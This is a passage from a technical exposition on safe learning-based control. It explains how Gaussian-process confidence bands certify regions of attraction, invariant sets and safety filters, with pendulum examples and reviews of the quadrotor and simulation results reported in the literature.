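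Safety is defined here as stability because a learning controller has to be able to recover from its own experiments. Leaving the region of attraction therefore counts as failure. Trials must not take the state out of the region, and policy changes must not shrink it. Since the controller may collect data only inside the region, a policy with a larger region also lets it collect data from more states.

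*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) solved an easier version of the problem, in continuous time and with a fixed policy. In continuous time, the rate of change of V is a linear function of the unknown error g. A Gaussian process for g therefore gives a Gaussian process for that rate, and one can look for the largest level set on which the upper end of its confidence band is negative. Because the policy is fixed, new data can improve only the estimate of the region, whereas the 2017 method also changes the policy and so can enlarge the region itself.

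### Testing the worst case on a grid

After n − 1 measurements, the band puts the next state within β_n σ_{n−1} of the prediction μ_{n−1}. If V changes by at most L_V per unit of distance, the next value of V is at most

u_n(x, u) = V(μ_{n−1}(x, u)) + L_V β_n σ_{n−1}(x, u)

The symbol u_n stands for a bound on V, not an input. Berkenkamp and colleagues also keep the best bound from earlier rounds, so the bound never loosens as data arrive.

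A computer can evaluate this bound only at finitely many states. The method therefore uses a grid on which every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point, and demands a larger drop at the grid points:

u_n(x, π(x)) < V(x) − L_ΔV τ, where L_ΔV = L_V L_f (L_π + 1) + L_V

The extra margin covers the states between grid points. Moving from a grid point to a state at distance τ changes V(x) by at most L_V τ. It also changes the control input by at most L_π τ, so the pair of state and input moves by at most (L_π + 1)τ. The next state therefore moves by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and the value of V there changes by at most L_V L_f(L_π + 1)τ. The bounds on the two changes in V add up to L_ΔV τ.

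For example, a pendulum follows x⁺ = 1.2x + u with a motor limit of one degree, the policy is u = −0.7x capped at that limit, and V(x) = |x|. The model predicts the next tilt correctly, but its error band is ±0.05x² degrees, which widens with tilt because the data come from small tilts. At 2 degrees, the prediction is 1.4 and the upper bound is 1.6, so V decreases for every outcome within the band. At 4 degrees, the prediction is 3.8 but the upper bound is 4.6, so the test fails even though the real tilt would shrink. With τ = 0.01, the test passes from 0.06 to about 2.8 degrees, while the true region of attraction ends at 5 degrees.

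A coarser grid with τ = 0.1 lowers the limit to 2.2 degrees. Much of this loss comes from the Lipschitz constants. L_ΔV is 1.2 × 1.7 + 1 = 3.04, but the change in V over one step never varies by more than 0.5 per degree of tilt. The policy partly cancels the growth of the tilt, and multiplying separate Lipschitz constants leaves out this cancellation.

The test also fails below 0.06 degrees, where the required margin exceeds the drop. No grid avoids this, because V goes to zero at the target. Near the target, the method relies on an initial policy π₀, which by assumption stabilises the real system in some small set. Berkenkamp and colleagues initialise the bounds so that this policy's states and inputs pass the test.

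The certified set is the largest level set {V ≤ c_n} in which every grid point passes. A single failing point stops the set from growing further, since a trajectory might go through that point. In each round, the idealised algorithm chooses the policy π_n that maximises c_n.

### Where the next measurement comes from

Following the policy is safe, but the controller may learn very little from doing so. If the pendulum obeys x⁺ = ax + bu with a and b unknown, and the controller always applies u = −0.7x, the data can determine only a − 0.7b. To learn a and b separately, the controller must sometimes depart from its policy.

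Such a trial input only has to keep the next state in the certified set, which is the invariance condition u_n(x, u) ≤ c_n. It does not have to reduce V, because π_n is held in reserve and can make the system converge from there. On the pendulum with a certified limit of 2.8 degrees, the Lyapunov decrease condition at 2 degrees permits only inputs below −0.63, while the trial condition permits every input up to +0.2. The controller can therefore observe the effect of an outward push that the decrease condition would forbid.

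The algorithm picks the permitted state-input pair with the widest gap between the upper and lower bounds on the next V. It drives the system there with π_n as a backup, takes a measurement, updates the model and starts the next round. On the pendulum, the widest gap is at the edge of the certified set. If data from there shrink the band to ±0.02x², the limit moves out to about 3.6 degrees. With no uncertainty left and the same grid, it would be about 4.8 degrees.

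The rule assumes that the system can reach the chosen state. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that unreachable states limit any safe exploration scheme in practice.

### What the theorems promise

Write R_π for the true region of attraction under a policy π, and S_n for the set of permitted trials. The paper's three main theorems are:

- *Theorem 2 (one policy).* If the grid test passes at every grid point with V(x) ≤ c, then with probability at least 1 − δ, V falls at every state of the level set, including those between grid points, and the level set is a region of attraction.
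- *Theorem 3 (all rounds).* With probability at least 1 − δ, {V ≤ c_n} ⊆ R_{π_n} for all n. The certified set never extends beyond the true region of the current policy.
- *Theorem 4 (exploration).* Suppose that g has a bounded RKHS norm and that β follows a formula containing this bound. Then, jointly with probability at least 1 − δ, the certified sets are correct in every round, f(x, u) lies in R_{π_n} for every permitted trial, and after a finite number n* of measurements, R̄_ε ⊆ S_n ⊆ R̄_0.

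In Theorem 4, R̄_ε is the set that an idealised algorithm could certify. This idealised algorithm starts from the same initial set, is given the Lipschitz constants and the best available policy, and can learn the next value of V to within ε wherever it is safe to measure. The actual algorithm eventually permits at least as many trials as the idealised one, and never permits a trial that the idealised one would reject with exact knowledge (ε = 0). Because both use the same V, the theorem does not guarantee the largest region of attraction that the system allows. The required n* is also large. It grows with the number of state-input pairs on the grid, and halving ε at least roughly quadruples it.

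With δ = 0.05, the chance of at least one false certificate under Theorem 3 stays at 5% however long learning continues, because δ applies once to the whole band. If each of 50 rounds instead carried a separate, independent 5% risk, that chance would be 92%.

### The simulated pendulum

The algorithm analyzed in the theorems has to search over all policies for the largest level set, which is intractable. The practical version first improves the policy by gradient descent on its expected cost, with a penalty for violating the decrease condition, and then computes the certified set for the resulting policy. This version loses the exploration guarantee, but the safety argument still holds because the controller collects data only inside a certified set and can return to the previous policy if an update makes the set smaller.

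Berkenkamp and colleagues tested this version on a simulated inverted pendulum with two states and too little torque to keep it from falling beyond a certain angle. Their prior model was a linearised pendulum with too low a mass and no friction. The best policy for that model pushes too weakly and stabilises the true pendulum only in a small region. The algorithm then trained a neural network policy with two hidden layers of 32 units each. After 50 data points, the certified region was much larger than the initial one and lay inside the trained policy's true region of attraction. The pendulum never fell during learning, and control performance improved markedly.

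The theorems' guarantee does not cover this run, because the experimenters fixed β at 2 to avoid the conservative theoretical band. They state that the decrease condition then holds with high probability for each state separately, rather than jointly for all states. That is not enough to certify a region of attraction, because one state where the condition fails can prevent a trajectory from converging to the target. The experimenters could confirm that the certified region was correct because they knew the simulation's true dynamics. On a real machine the true dynamics are unknown, so the certificate would depend entirely on the band.

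Recent work still has such gaps between theorem and experiment. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the band with random functions drawn from a Gaussian process. If at least one function is close enough to the true dynamics, a policy that satisfies the constraints on every function also satisfies them on the real system. The number of functions needed for one to be close enough with high probability can be large, and the experiments use far fewer.

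### Finding a Lyapunov function

The theorems assume that V is given. In the pendulum experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues used the policy's cost-to-go, which is the total cost that the system accumulates on its way to the target. Reinforcement learning already computes this function. Without discounting, V(x) = r + V(next state), so V falls by r at each step if the cost r is positive at every state except the target. Their experiment uses a discount factor γ below 1, so the equation becomes V(x) = r + γV(next state), and V falls only where r exceeds (1 − γ)V(x). The cost-to-go is then only a candidate Lyapunov function, which the grid test has to confirm.

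A poorly chosen V can leave most of the region of attraction uncertified, as the narrow ellipse did in the previous section's two-coordinate example. In *Bayesian Safe Learning and Control with Sum-of-Squares Analysis and Polynomial Kernels*, Devonport, Yin and Arcak (2020) compute V and the policy together, without a grid. They choose a polynomial kernel so that the mean and variance of the Gaussian process are also polynomials. The Lyapunov condition then requires that some polynomial is never negative, and to prove this it is enough to write that polynomial as a sum of squares. For example, x⁴ − 2x² + 1 is never negative because it equals (x² − 1)².

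The condition only has to hold inside the level set V ≤ c and for errors d within the band. Ignoring small terms that make the inequality strict, and with one unknown component, the computer looks for sums of squares s₀, s₁ and s₂ with

−V̇ = s₀ + s₁(c − V) + s₂(η²σ² − d²)

Here V̇ is the rate of change of V under the policy, the mean model and the error d, and η corresponds to β. Inside the level set and the band, both brackets are non-negative, so V cannot increase. Searching for V, the policy and the multipliers together is a non-convex problem, so Devonport and colleagues alternate between two easier problems, one with V fixed and the other with the policy and multiplier s₁ fixed.

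The test system was a pendulum that cannot return from more than 30 degrees because of its torque limit. Before collecting any data, the method certified recovery from rest for angles up to ±4.5 degrees. It then collected data on a single trajectory, starting from 3 degrees. The exploration policy steered towards uncertain states while requiring that V not rise for either extreme of the band, a stricter condition than the 2017 method's rule for trials. With these data, the certified range grew to ±16.5 degrees, a little over half of the physical limit.

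The method computes its initial controller from the prior model and the prior band, so it relies on assumptions about the kernel rather than on a given controller. If the designer chooses too small a prior variance, the first certificate is wrong. The experiment sets η to 3 instead of deriving it from the confidence theorem. The true dynamics must also be close to a polynomial, which excludes contacts and other abrupt changes.

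Neural networks offer more flexible Lyapunov functions. A network can satisfy the decrease condition at every training point but violate it between those points, so the condition has to be checked separately from training. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) adds a neural component to a quadratic function and passes the result to an SMT solver, a program that either finds a state violating given inequalities or proves that none exists. FOSSIL, one of the tools that Schoellig and colleagues list, also synthesizes and formally verifies neural Lyapunov functions.

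*Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) certifies a region of attraction for systems with random disturbances. A neural network approximates the solution of a differential equation that describes the region. In the paper's experiments, the verified region was larger than the one from a sum-of-squares Lyapunov function.

A solver of this kind needs the dynamics as explicit formulas. If the formulas contain only a learned model's mean prediction, the solver would certify the wrong system. They must also include the band around the mean, for instance as a bounded error d, as Devonport and colleagues do.

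### Checking more than a few dimensions

With 100 grid points per axis, the pendulum's two states need 10,000 points. A quadrotor has 12 states (position, orientation and their rates of change), so it would need 10²⁴ points at the same spacing. Keeping τ fixed would require even more, because τ limits the sum of the deviations along all axes, so the spacing along each axis has to shrink as axes are added. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge this curse of dimensionality, but point out that the check does not have to run in real time, because the controller can keep using a certified policy while the next check runs. For larger systems they suggest an adaptive grid.

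For the simple pendulum, an adaptive grid would need fewer tests than a uniform one. If the model is exact, V falls by 0.6 at a tilt of 2 degrees, so with the constant 3.04, one test there covers all tilts within about 0.2 degrees. At 4.9 degrees, V falls by only 0.02, and one test covers less than 0.007 degrees on either side. A uniform grid has to use the finest spacing everywhere.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) applies this idea, known as branch and bound, to neural Lyapunov functions. For each box of states, the verifier computes lower and upper bounds on the quantity that must be non-negative throughout the box. The box passes if the lower bound is non-negative and fails if the upper bound is negative. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box and repeats the check on the smaller boxes.

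The paper contributes tighter bounds, up to third order. Halving the width of a box makes a Lipschitz bound twice as accurate, but it makes a bound that uses the slope at the centre and a limit on the curvature four times as accurate, so far fewer boxes need splitting. The paper reports that its bounds require slightly more computation per box but greatly reduce the search. It still describes verification as the main challenge in training neural Lyapunov functions, because interval methods often give useless bounds on large domains and SMT solvers scale poorly. The 2025 work on stochastic systems also identifies high dimension as a significant unsolved difficulty, both for generating training data and for verification.

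### Starting without a stabilising policy

The assumption that an initial policy is available is the hardest to meet for a system that nobody has modelled. Without a controller, an unstable system soon moves far from the target, so its data contain little information about behaviour nearby. *An adaptive data sampling strategy for stabilizing dynamical systems via controller inference* (2025) proposes a method that stabilises the system while collecting data. In numerical experiments, the method learned stabilising controllers with up to ten times fewer samples than unguided data collection. Such a controller could serve as π₀ once someone has established the small region in which it works.

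*TRUST* (2025) constructs a stabilising or a safe controller directly from one recorded trajectory, without an explicit model. The trajectory must be rich enough to meet a rank condition, which the pendulum data collected under the fixed policy u = −0.7x would fail. The certificate comes after the recording, so it does not guarantee stability or safety during data collection.

*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) starts from a linear approximation of the system, which engineers often have, and uses it to compute a standard linear controller and a quadratic V. A Gaussian process learns the nonlinear remainder. At each step, a small optimisation problem keeps the input close to the linear controller's output and requires V to fall for every remainder within the band. Berkenkamp and colleagues also suggested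 designing π₀ from the prior model, so the advance is that the check runs at the current state during operation, without a grid over the whole state space.

On a simulated system with two states, the certified set grew by 27.7% over 12 rounds and the system never violated a constraint. Nearly all of the growth came in the fourth round, when the model's prediction error fell by about four fifths. In the first three rounds, the model's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value at only 37% of the test points. The method's band is somewhat wider than those intervals (β is about 2.5), but probably not wide enough to correct for this. The absence of violations in those rounds is therefore weak evidence for the certificate.

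Tonini and colleagues also simulated three connected water tanks whose levels had to stay between 45% and 87%. Without the safety layer, one level fell to 44.8%, but with it, no level left this range in about 2,000 seconds. The exact Gaussian process took 66.5 seconds per query, too long for a controller that acts every second. An approximation with 20 representative points took 0.028 seconds, and its nominal 95% intervals covered 94.5% of the test points.

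The formal guarantee is weaker than that of the 2017 theorems in two respects. First, it applies to single steps, so guaranteeing a whole run requires dividing the permitted risk among its steps. For a total risk of 5% over 2,000 steps, each step may fail with a probability of at most 0.0025%. Second, the certified set contains every state at which some input makes V fall, even if these states do not fill a level set. The state can therefore leave the certified set while V falls, landing at a point where no input passes the test. The invariance argument works only on a level set that lies entirely inside the certified set, which the 2017 method ensures by testing every grid point below c_n.

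## How is an invariant set certified from a learned model?

One can certify a set as invariant if every state in it has an admissible input that keeps the next state in the set for every outcome within the learned model's confidence band. Unlike the Lyapunov test, this test does not require progress towards a target.

The pendulum x⁺ = 1.2x + u has a motor limit of one degree and a model error of at most 0.05x² degrees. Allowing for this error shrinks the set that can be certified. At full force, the worst possible next tilt is 1.2x − 1 + 0.05x², which is no larger than x up to about 2.9 degrees. The interval from −2.9 to 2.9 is therefore control invariant for every system within the error bound. The true error here is zero, so the true kernel extends to 5 degrees. At a tilt of 2 degrees, the controller can stay in the certified interval with any input from −1 to +0.3, which is 65% of the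 motor's range. Requiring x² to decrease in the worst case would leave only 20%.

### Safety filters

Engineers can use such a set to build a safety filter and attach it to a learning algorithm. The filter passes a proposed input only if that input keeps the system in the set whatever the model error, and otherwise substitutes a different one. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) want such a framework to keep the system safe with high probability, work with any learning algorithm, and interfere only when necessary.

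Filters differ in which input they substitute for one that fails the check. Suppose the pendulum is at 2 degrees and the learner proposes an input of +0.8. A filter can substitute the closest input that passes, +0.3, after which the tilt may reach 2.9 degrees, where only full force would pass. It can also substitute the safest input, −1, after which the tilt is at most 1.6 degrees. The safest input changes the learner's input more but leaves more room for model error, which is why Fisac and colleagues choose it.

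The hard part of building a safety filter is determining from a learned model which states and inputs are safe. One can compute the whole safe set in advance, write down a barrier function and test it against the model, or search for a safe plan from the current state.

### A game against the model error

Fisac and colleagues compute the invariant set in advance, in continuous time. They write the dynamics as ẋ = f(x, u, d(x)), where f is a known function and d(x) is the unknown model error at state x. They estimate d by fitting a Gaussian process to the difference between observed and predicted motion. At each state, the error is given a range D(x), which is the predicted error plus or minus z standard deviations. With one error component and a 95% range, z is 1.96.

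The safety analysis then treats the error as an opponent that may choose any value in D(x) at any moment. This is cautious, because the real error is a fixed function of the state and is not chosen to cause a crash. Let l(x) be a margin that is non-negative exactly on the constraint set, such as the distance to the nearest wall. The controller maximizes the smallest margin along the trajectory, and the opponent minimizes it. Let W(x) be the smallest margin when both play optimally from state x. The states with W(x) ≥ 0 are those from which the controller can respect the constraints forever, against every error in the range.

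A computer finds W by working backwards from a final time T, at which W(x, T) = l(x), and solving

min{ l(x) − W, ∂W/∂t + max_u min_d (∂W/∂x · f(x, u, d)) } = 0

At each state, either the current margin is already the smallest, or W changes at the rate set by the best input and the worst error. As T grows, W stops depending on time within the safe set. The input that achieves the maximum is the safest at that state.

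Suppose a model predicts that full thrust gives a small helicopter a net upward acceleration of 5 metres per second squared. If the helicopter is falling at 2 metres per second, it needs 2²/(2 × 5) = 0.4 metres to stop. If the true acceleration could be as much as 1.5 metres per second squared lower, it could need 0.57 metres, so the boundary of the safe set is 17 centimetres higher at that speed.

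The resulting filter passes every proposed input while W(x) > 0 and applies the safest input otherwise. It can wait until the boundary because a continuous trajectory cannot leave the set without touching it. (A filter that acts in discrete steps has to check the next state instead, since the system may jump over the boundary.)

This argument also shows that the error range only has to be correct on the boundary of the set being certified. Fisac and colleagues prove that if the range contains the true error at every state with W(x) = α, for some α ≥ 0, then the set of states with W(x) ≥ α is invariant under the safest input, even if the range is wrong everywhere else. For example, suppose a continuous-time pendulum follows ẋ = 0.2x + u + d(x), with a motor limit of 1, an error range of ±0.2 and a tilt limit of 3 degrees. Here W(x) = 3 − |x|. Beyond 2.5 degrees, the true error pushes outward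 at 0.6, three times the assumed maximum. If the filter waits until 3 degrees to intervene, the rod falls even at full force. If it intervenes at 2.4 degrees, where the range is correct, the rod never tilts past that angle.

The filter has to estimate from data which level α is trustworthy. In the strongest version of the method, it computes the probability that the range is correct along an entire level between the current state and the boundary, given all measurements so far. If that probability drops to a chosen threshold, the filter intervenes early. This is a joint probability over infinitely many states, so the filter has to approximate it by sampling points on the level. The numerical methods that Fisac and colleagues cite can handle only about 25 points at once.

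They therefore also propose a check that requires much less computation and considers only the current state. Suppose the original range was 0 ± 1.96, and new measurements move the prediction to 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The probability that the true error lies in the original range then falls from 95% to about 82%, so a filter with a 90% threshold would intervene. The guarantee is weaker. With at least the threshold probability, the safest input does not reduce W at this moment.

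### What the quadrotor flights showed

Fisac and colleagues tested the framework on quadrotors that learned to follow a target height in a room with a ceiling at 2.8 metres. The safety analysis had only two states, altitude and vertical speed, because an on-board controller handled the remaining motion.

In one flight, the learning controller started with all its weights at zero, so it initially let the quadrotor drop. The safety filter used a fixed error range of ±1.5 metres per second squared, which was neither learned nor checked online. It applied full thrust and stopped the fall a little above the floor. The filter kept intervening for roughly the first 40 seconds, which slowed the learning because measurements made during an override contain little information about what the learner's own commands would do. By 60 seconds the quadrotor was roughly following its target, and it never crashed.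 The filter's safety guarantee was deterministic, provided the true error always stayed within the fixed range.

A second flight added the Gaussian process and the check that needs little computation. After 10 seconds of data, the computer took about 2 seconds to produce a new safe set, which was too large because it was based on few measurements. The quadrotor soon measured errors close to the edge of the predicted range, and the filter repeatedly kept it away from the ground. The next set, based on 20 seconds of data, was between the initial cautious set and the overly large one in size, and the quadrotor could follow its target again.

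In the third test, a fan on the floor blew at a lighter quadrotor, starting at about 45 seconds. The on-board controller had to work harder to keep the quadrotor level, which affected its vertical motion in a way the two-state model did not include. The quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly without the online check, but when the check was used, the filter detected the mismatch and kept the quadrotor out of the airflow for the rest of the flight.

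The fan test is good evidence that a model should be monitored while it is in use, though the paper shows only one flight with the check and one without. It is weaker evidence for the probabilistic guarantee, because the 95% range applies to each state separately. All the flights with a check also used the version that needs less computation, which Fisac and colleagues call only a heuristic with respect to global safety. The method needs a grid over the state space, so it is hard to apply to systems with many state variables unless they split into loosely connected parts.

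### When no input passes the barrier test

A barrier function avoids the grid, because the designer supplies the set as the states with h(x) ≥ 0 and the filter only tests the current state. In continuous time, the barrier condition says that h may not fall faster than α(h(x)). Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates*, tighten it by the confidence band:

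∇h(x) · μ(x, u) − L_h β σ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here μ is the predicted rate of change of the state, ∇h is the gradient of h, L_h bounds how fast h changes with the state, and σ combines the uncertainties of all state components. The first term is the predicted rate of change of h, and the second is the most that a model error within the band can reduce it. If a sufficiently smooth policy satisfies the inequality everywhere, the set is invariant with probability at least 1 − δ. The band holds for all states and inputs at once, unlike the ranges in the quadrotor flights.

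For systems in which the input enters linearly, the filter can find the closest input that passes the test by solving a standard convex problem. But the model's uncertainty σ also depends on the input and is large for inputs that are rare in the data, so with little data, every input may fail the test.

At 2 degrees, with h(x) = 3 − |x| and α(r) = 0.5r, the continuous-time pendulum's tilt may grow by at most 0.5 degrees per second. The model predicts a rate of 0.4 + u, with an uncertainty of 0.3 + 0.9|u| because the motor's effect is poorly known. The rate could be as high as 0.7 with no force and 0.6 with full inward force, so no input passes, although full inward force would work very well on the real pendulum. If more data reduce the uncertainty to 0.3 + 0.2|u|, every inward force of at least 0.25 passes.

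Most earlier methods switch to a backup controller in this situation, but Capone and colleagues assume that none exists. Their algorithm adds the uncertainty term that the safety test subtracts, which gives an optimistic estimate of the rate of change of h, and applies the input with the highest estimate. This input moves the system away from the boundary or, if the estimate was too optimistic, produces a measurement that corrects the model. On the pendulum, the algorithm applies full force inward. If the model had no information about the motor, the estimate would be equally high for pushing outward, and the remaining margin would have to be large enough for a first push in the wrong direction.

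The proof must show that the algorithm learns enough before the system can cross the margin, its distance to the boundary. Whenever no input passes, the uncertainty at the chosen input exceeds a fixed minimum. But the sum of the variances at N successive measurement points grows only like a power of log N, so the algorithm can fail to find a passing input only a limited number of times, say ΔN. A known limit on the system's speed gives the shortest time in which it could reach the boundary, and the algorithm takes ΔN measurements within that time. For a margin of 1 degree, a maximum speed of 2 degrees per second and ΔN = 1,000, it would have to measure, update the model and choose a new input every half millisecond.

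Capone and colleagues describe this as the first algorithm to guarantee safety through online learning without a prior model or a backup controller. It still requires a good deal of prior knowledge:

- a valid barrier function h, with a margin ε by which some input can beat the barrier condition at every state;
- bounds on the speed of the system and on the RKHS norm of the unknown dynamics;
- measurements of the state's rate of change with independent Gaussian noise, taken as often as the theorem requires.

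The barrier function is the hardest item on this list to supply. On the pendulum with a motor limit of 1, h(x) = 3 − |x| is valid and h(x) = 6 − |x| is not, because the motor cannot hold the rod beyond 5 degrees. To tell the two apart, the designer must know how fast the tilt grows and how strong the motor is. The method therefore requires prior knowledge of the dynamics, even though it can work without an explicit model.

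Capone and colleagues tested the algorithm in two simulations. In the first, a car with cruise control had to stay 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. The algorithm had no prior model of the car and used 10 data points to tune the kernel. It often found no passing input during roughly the first 6 seconds, but after that it no longer needed to explore. In the second, it had a partial prior model of a quadrotor and stopped needing to explore after about 2 seconds. Neither the car nor the quadrotor left its safe set. Both simulations used a time step of 10⁻⁵ seconds instead of the number of measurements from the theorem, which can be very conservative. This time step could require up to 100,000 model updates per second, far more than most real controllers could manage.

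They also ran 100 simulations from different starting states with limits on the sampling rate. At low rates the algorithm sometimes failed, but less often than a version that explored with random inputs.

### Plans that end in a known safe set

At each step, the predictive filter described earlier searches for a plan that ends in a small invariant terminal set, so it does not need a precomputed set or a barrier function for the whole region. With a learned model, the plan must respect the constraints and end in that set for every model within the confidence band. If a later search fails, the system follows the last plan found, and once it reaches the terminal set, a known policy keeps it there.

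For the discrete-time pendulum with an error of up to 0.05x², tilts of up to 1 degree can serve as the terminal set, because the policy u = −0.7x keeps the next tilt within 0.55 degrees. With a one-step plan, the filter can certify tilts of up to 1.56 degrees. Three steps extend this to 2.26 degrees and five to 2.60, and longer plans approach the limit of about 2.9. These plans can react to the states that occur, so the motor does not have to push at full force all the way. The filter only has to find a plan from the rod's current state, without computing these intervals, which makes the approach attractive for systems with too many state variables for a grid.

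The terminal set often comes from a Lyapunov function. On the pendulum, x² falls throughout the terminal set for every model in the band, so the set is also a region of attraction. The permissive guarantee therefore depends on a strict one, which only has to hold in a small region near the target.

In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) use such plans for exploration. Their algorithm chooses the plans itself rather than filtering another controller's inputs. They suggest building the terminal set by sampling models from the band and computing a Lyapunov function that works for all of them. Each updated band keeps only models that agree with every earlier band, so the band can only shrink, and a plan that was safe for all models before an update is still safe afterward.

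A plan must also pass through a state where at least one model in the band predicts high uncertainty. The system may never get there, because its dynamics are unknown, but it learns something either way. If it ends up far from the predicted path, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the way, and the measurements show where. If it stays close, it collects data near the uncertain state.

Small errors can add up over a long plan. If one step can magnify a deviation by a factor of 1.2, as on the uncontrolled pendulum, a model error of 0.001 degrees per step can grow into a deviation of 0.19 degrees over 20 steps. The algorithm has to account for this growth when it decides how much uncertainty is worth investigating.

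The main theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system satisfies all constraints at all times and exploration ends after a finite number of rounds. Halving the uncertainty threshold for collecting data at least quadruples the bound on the number of rounds. By the end, the algorithm can certify essentially every safe plan that it could have discovered through small changes to plans already known to be safe. It cannot find a separate group of safe plans if reaching them would require trying a plan that might be unsafe. For the squared exponential kernel, a common choice for very smooth functions, Prajapat and colleagues report that the number of measurements is close to the minimum any algorithm would need.

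The theorem assumes a known bound on the RKHS norm, bounded noise, Lipschitz continuity and an initial safe set. The system must also be able to move between any two states of that set within a fixed time, under every model in the band. This last condition is much stronger than invariance. For example, the spaceship that can hover at one height but never climb back would violate it if its safe set included the other heights.

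The method does not require resets. Much earlier work on safe exploration lets the experimenter return the system to its starting point between trials, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, had already avoided resets in an easier setting, where the dynamics are known but the constraints, such as the positions of obstacles, are not. That setting is easier because a robot with known dynamics can plan a route to an exact measurement location and back, whereas unknown dynamics make both journeys uncertain.

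In practice, the algorithm cannot check every model in the band either, so Prajapat and colleagues approximate the set of possible trajectories with a finite number of sampled models. They also restrict the plans to simple feedback rules, and they demonstrate this version on car racing and drone navigation.

### Learning viability from failures

All of these methods need a model of the dynamics, or at least a barrier function that reflects them. Heim and colleagues study what a learner can do without either. Their safety measure Λ(x) is the amount of the input range at state x that keeps the system in the viability kernel, so a low value means that few inputs still work. On the discrete-time pendulum, the motor's range is 2 degrees wide. With the true dynamics, the whole range is viable at a tilt of 2 degrees, but only 1.2 degrees of it is viable at a tilt of 4 degrees, and 0.24 degrees at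 a tilt of 4.8 degrees.

The learner assigns each state-input pair the measure of the next state. If the system fails, the value is zero. Otherwise, the learner uses its current estimate of that measure, which may be wrong. It therefore learns which states are unsafe by working backwards from the failures, first to states that fail in one step, then to states that fail in two, and so on. This can take a while on the pendulum, because a rod at 5.1 degrees will inevitably fail but, with the motor at full force, takes 22 steps to pass the 10-degree limit.

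For a finite number of states and inputs, Heim and colleagues prove that the estimates for unviable state-input pairs converge to zero under unlimited random sampling. To find the viable pairs as well, the learner must start with optimistic estimates, which make it more likely to visit failure states. Safety is guaranteed only after the measure has converged, so there is no guarantee during learning, when it is most needed.

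The practical version uses a Gaussian process for the measure and gives up the convergence guarantee. It also keeps two estimates of the viable set, an optimistic one for updating the measure and a cautious one for choosing inputs. Heim and colleagues tested it on two simulated systems:

| System | Samples | Failure rate | Failures (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering spaceship | 250 | 8% | about 20 |
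| Running robot with a springy leg | 500 | 8% | about 40 |

In both cases, the learner eventually approximated the viable set well. For the running robot, many of the failures occurred along one edge where the measure drops abruptly, whereas the Gaussian process assumes that it is smooth. The paper gives no failure rate for a learner without the measure, so it is hard to say how many failures the measure prevented. Heim and colleagues recommend the approach for systems that are difficult to model and whose failures are costly but not critical, such as small legged robots.

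A learner can reduce the number of failures by not mapping the whole viable set. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021), a filter makes a given policy safe by choosing the viable input closest to the policy's own. The learned constraint has to rule out only the unviable inputs that the filter might choose. Suppose the pendulum's policy is to leave the motor off. At 4.5 degrees, the closest viable input is −0.4. The constraint must exclude everything above −0.4 and up to +0.4, because these inputs are at least as close to zero. It may wrongly allow inputs above +0.4, since the filter would never pick them. The policy u = −0.7x, capped at the motor's limit, never takes the pendulum out of the kernel, so the constraint doesn't have to exclude any inputs for it.

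In a test on the spaceship, the learner failed 4 times in 20 short episodes, the last time in episode 15, and used 196 samples in total. Its final policy differed from the best viable one by 2% of the input range on average, although its constraint left out 43% of the viable set. However, the learner can avoid mapping the whole viable set only if the policy is fixed. If a learning controller changes its policy, other unviable inputs may become the closest ones, and the filter may never have learned to exclude them. With a policy that chose inputs at random, the learner had to map nearly the whole viable set.

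### Progress, convergence and states outside the set

A system can satisfy any of these certificates without doing anything useful. Suppose a badly trained controller always proposes pushing the discrete-time pendulum outward at full force, and a filter replaces each proposal with the closest safe input. With the error range given above and the filter working as designed, the rod settles at about 2.6 degrees. The motor holds it there by pushing inward at half its full force, while the controller keeps proposing an outward push.

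Guaranteeing progress as well requires a separate objective. Prajapat and colleagues add one by extending their exploration algorithm to maximise a reward. In each round, the extended algorithm compares the highest reward possible under any model in the band with a reward it can guarantee under all of them, and it stops when the two are close. The resulting policy's reward over the planning horizon is almost as high as that of the best safe policy of the kind that exploration can discover. For this result, they also assume that the model is already accurate inside the terminal set.

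A high reward over a finite horizon does not imply convergence. But if the terminal set comes from a Lyapunov function, the system can always converge by following its current plan into the terminal set and then applying the known policy, which takes it to the target, or close to it if there is noise. The system never has to do this. The safest input of Fisac and colleagues does not provide this option in general, because it steers towards states with a large margin, wherever they are.

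Outside the certified set, the guarantees end, but recovery may still be possible. If something knocks the pendulum to 3.5 degrees, no input passes the worst-case test for the interval of ±2.9 degrees. In reality, full force would bring the rod back to 3.2 and then 2.84 degrees. The filter of Fisac and colleagues applies its safest input outside the set too, so it would recover here. A predictive filter without a repair such as a predictive barrier function would find no plan and return no input. From 5.5 degrees, no filter could bring the rod back. The edge of the true viability kernel, which is unknown, lies between these two angles.

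## Why can a confidence bound not give a deterministic guarantee?

A confidence bound cannot give a deterministic guarantee because noisy measurements never fully rule out a system. A dangerous system can produce any measurements that a safe one can, though less often. The bound limits the probability that such measurements lead to a false certificate, but it cannot reduce that probability to zero.

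Certificates of convergence and of invariance both rest on the same two statements:

1. If the true dynamics lie inside the confidence band, the property holds.
2. The true dynamics lie inside the band with probability at least 1 − δ.

If the confidence band contains the true dynamics, the system is provably safe. This proof involves no probability because it covers the worst case over every system in the band, like the proofs for disturbances with hard limits. Berkenkamp and colleagues give such a proof for regions of attraction, and Fisac and colleagues give one for invariant sets. The overall guarantee is probabilistic only because the band might not contain the true dynamics. If it doesn't, the proof doesn't apply, and the system may or may not fail.

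Take the pendulum with the weak motor again, but with an unknown growth factor a:

x⁺ = ax + u, with −0.5 ≤ u ≤ 0.5 and |x| ≤ 3

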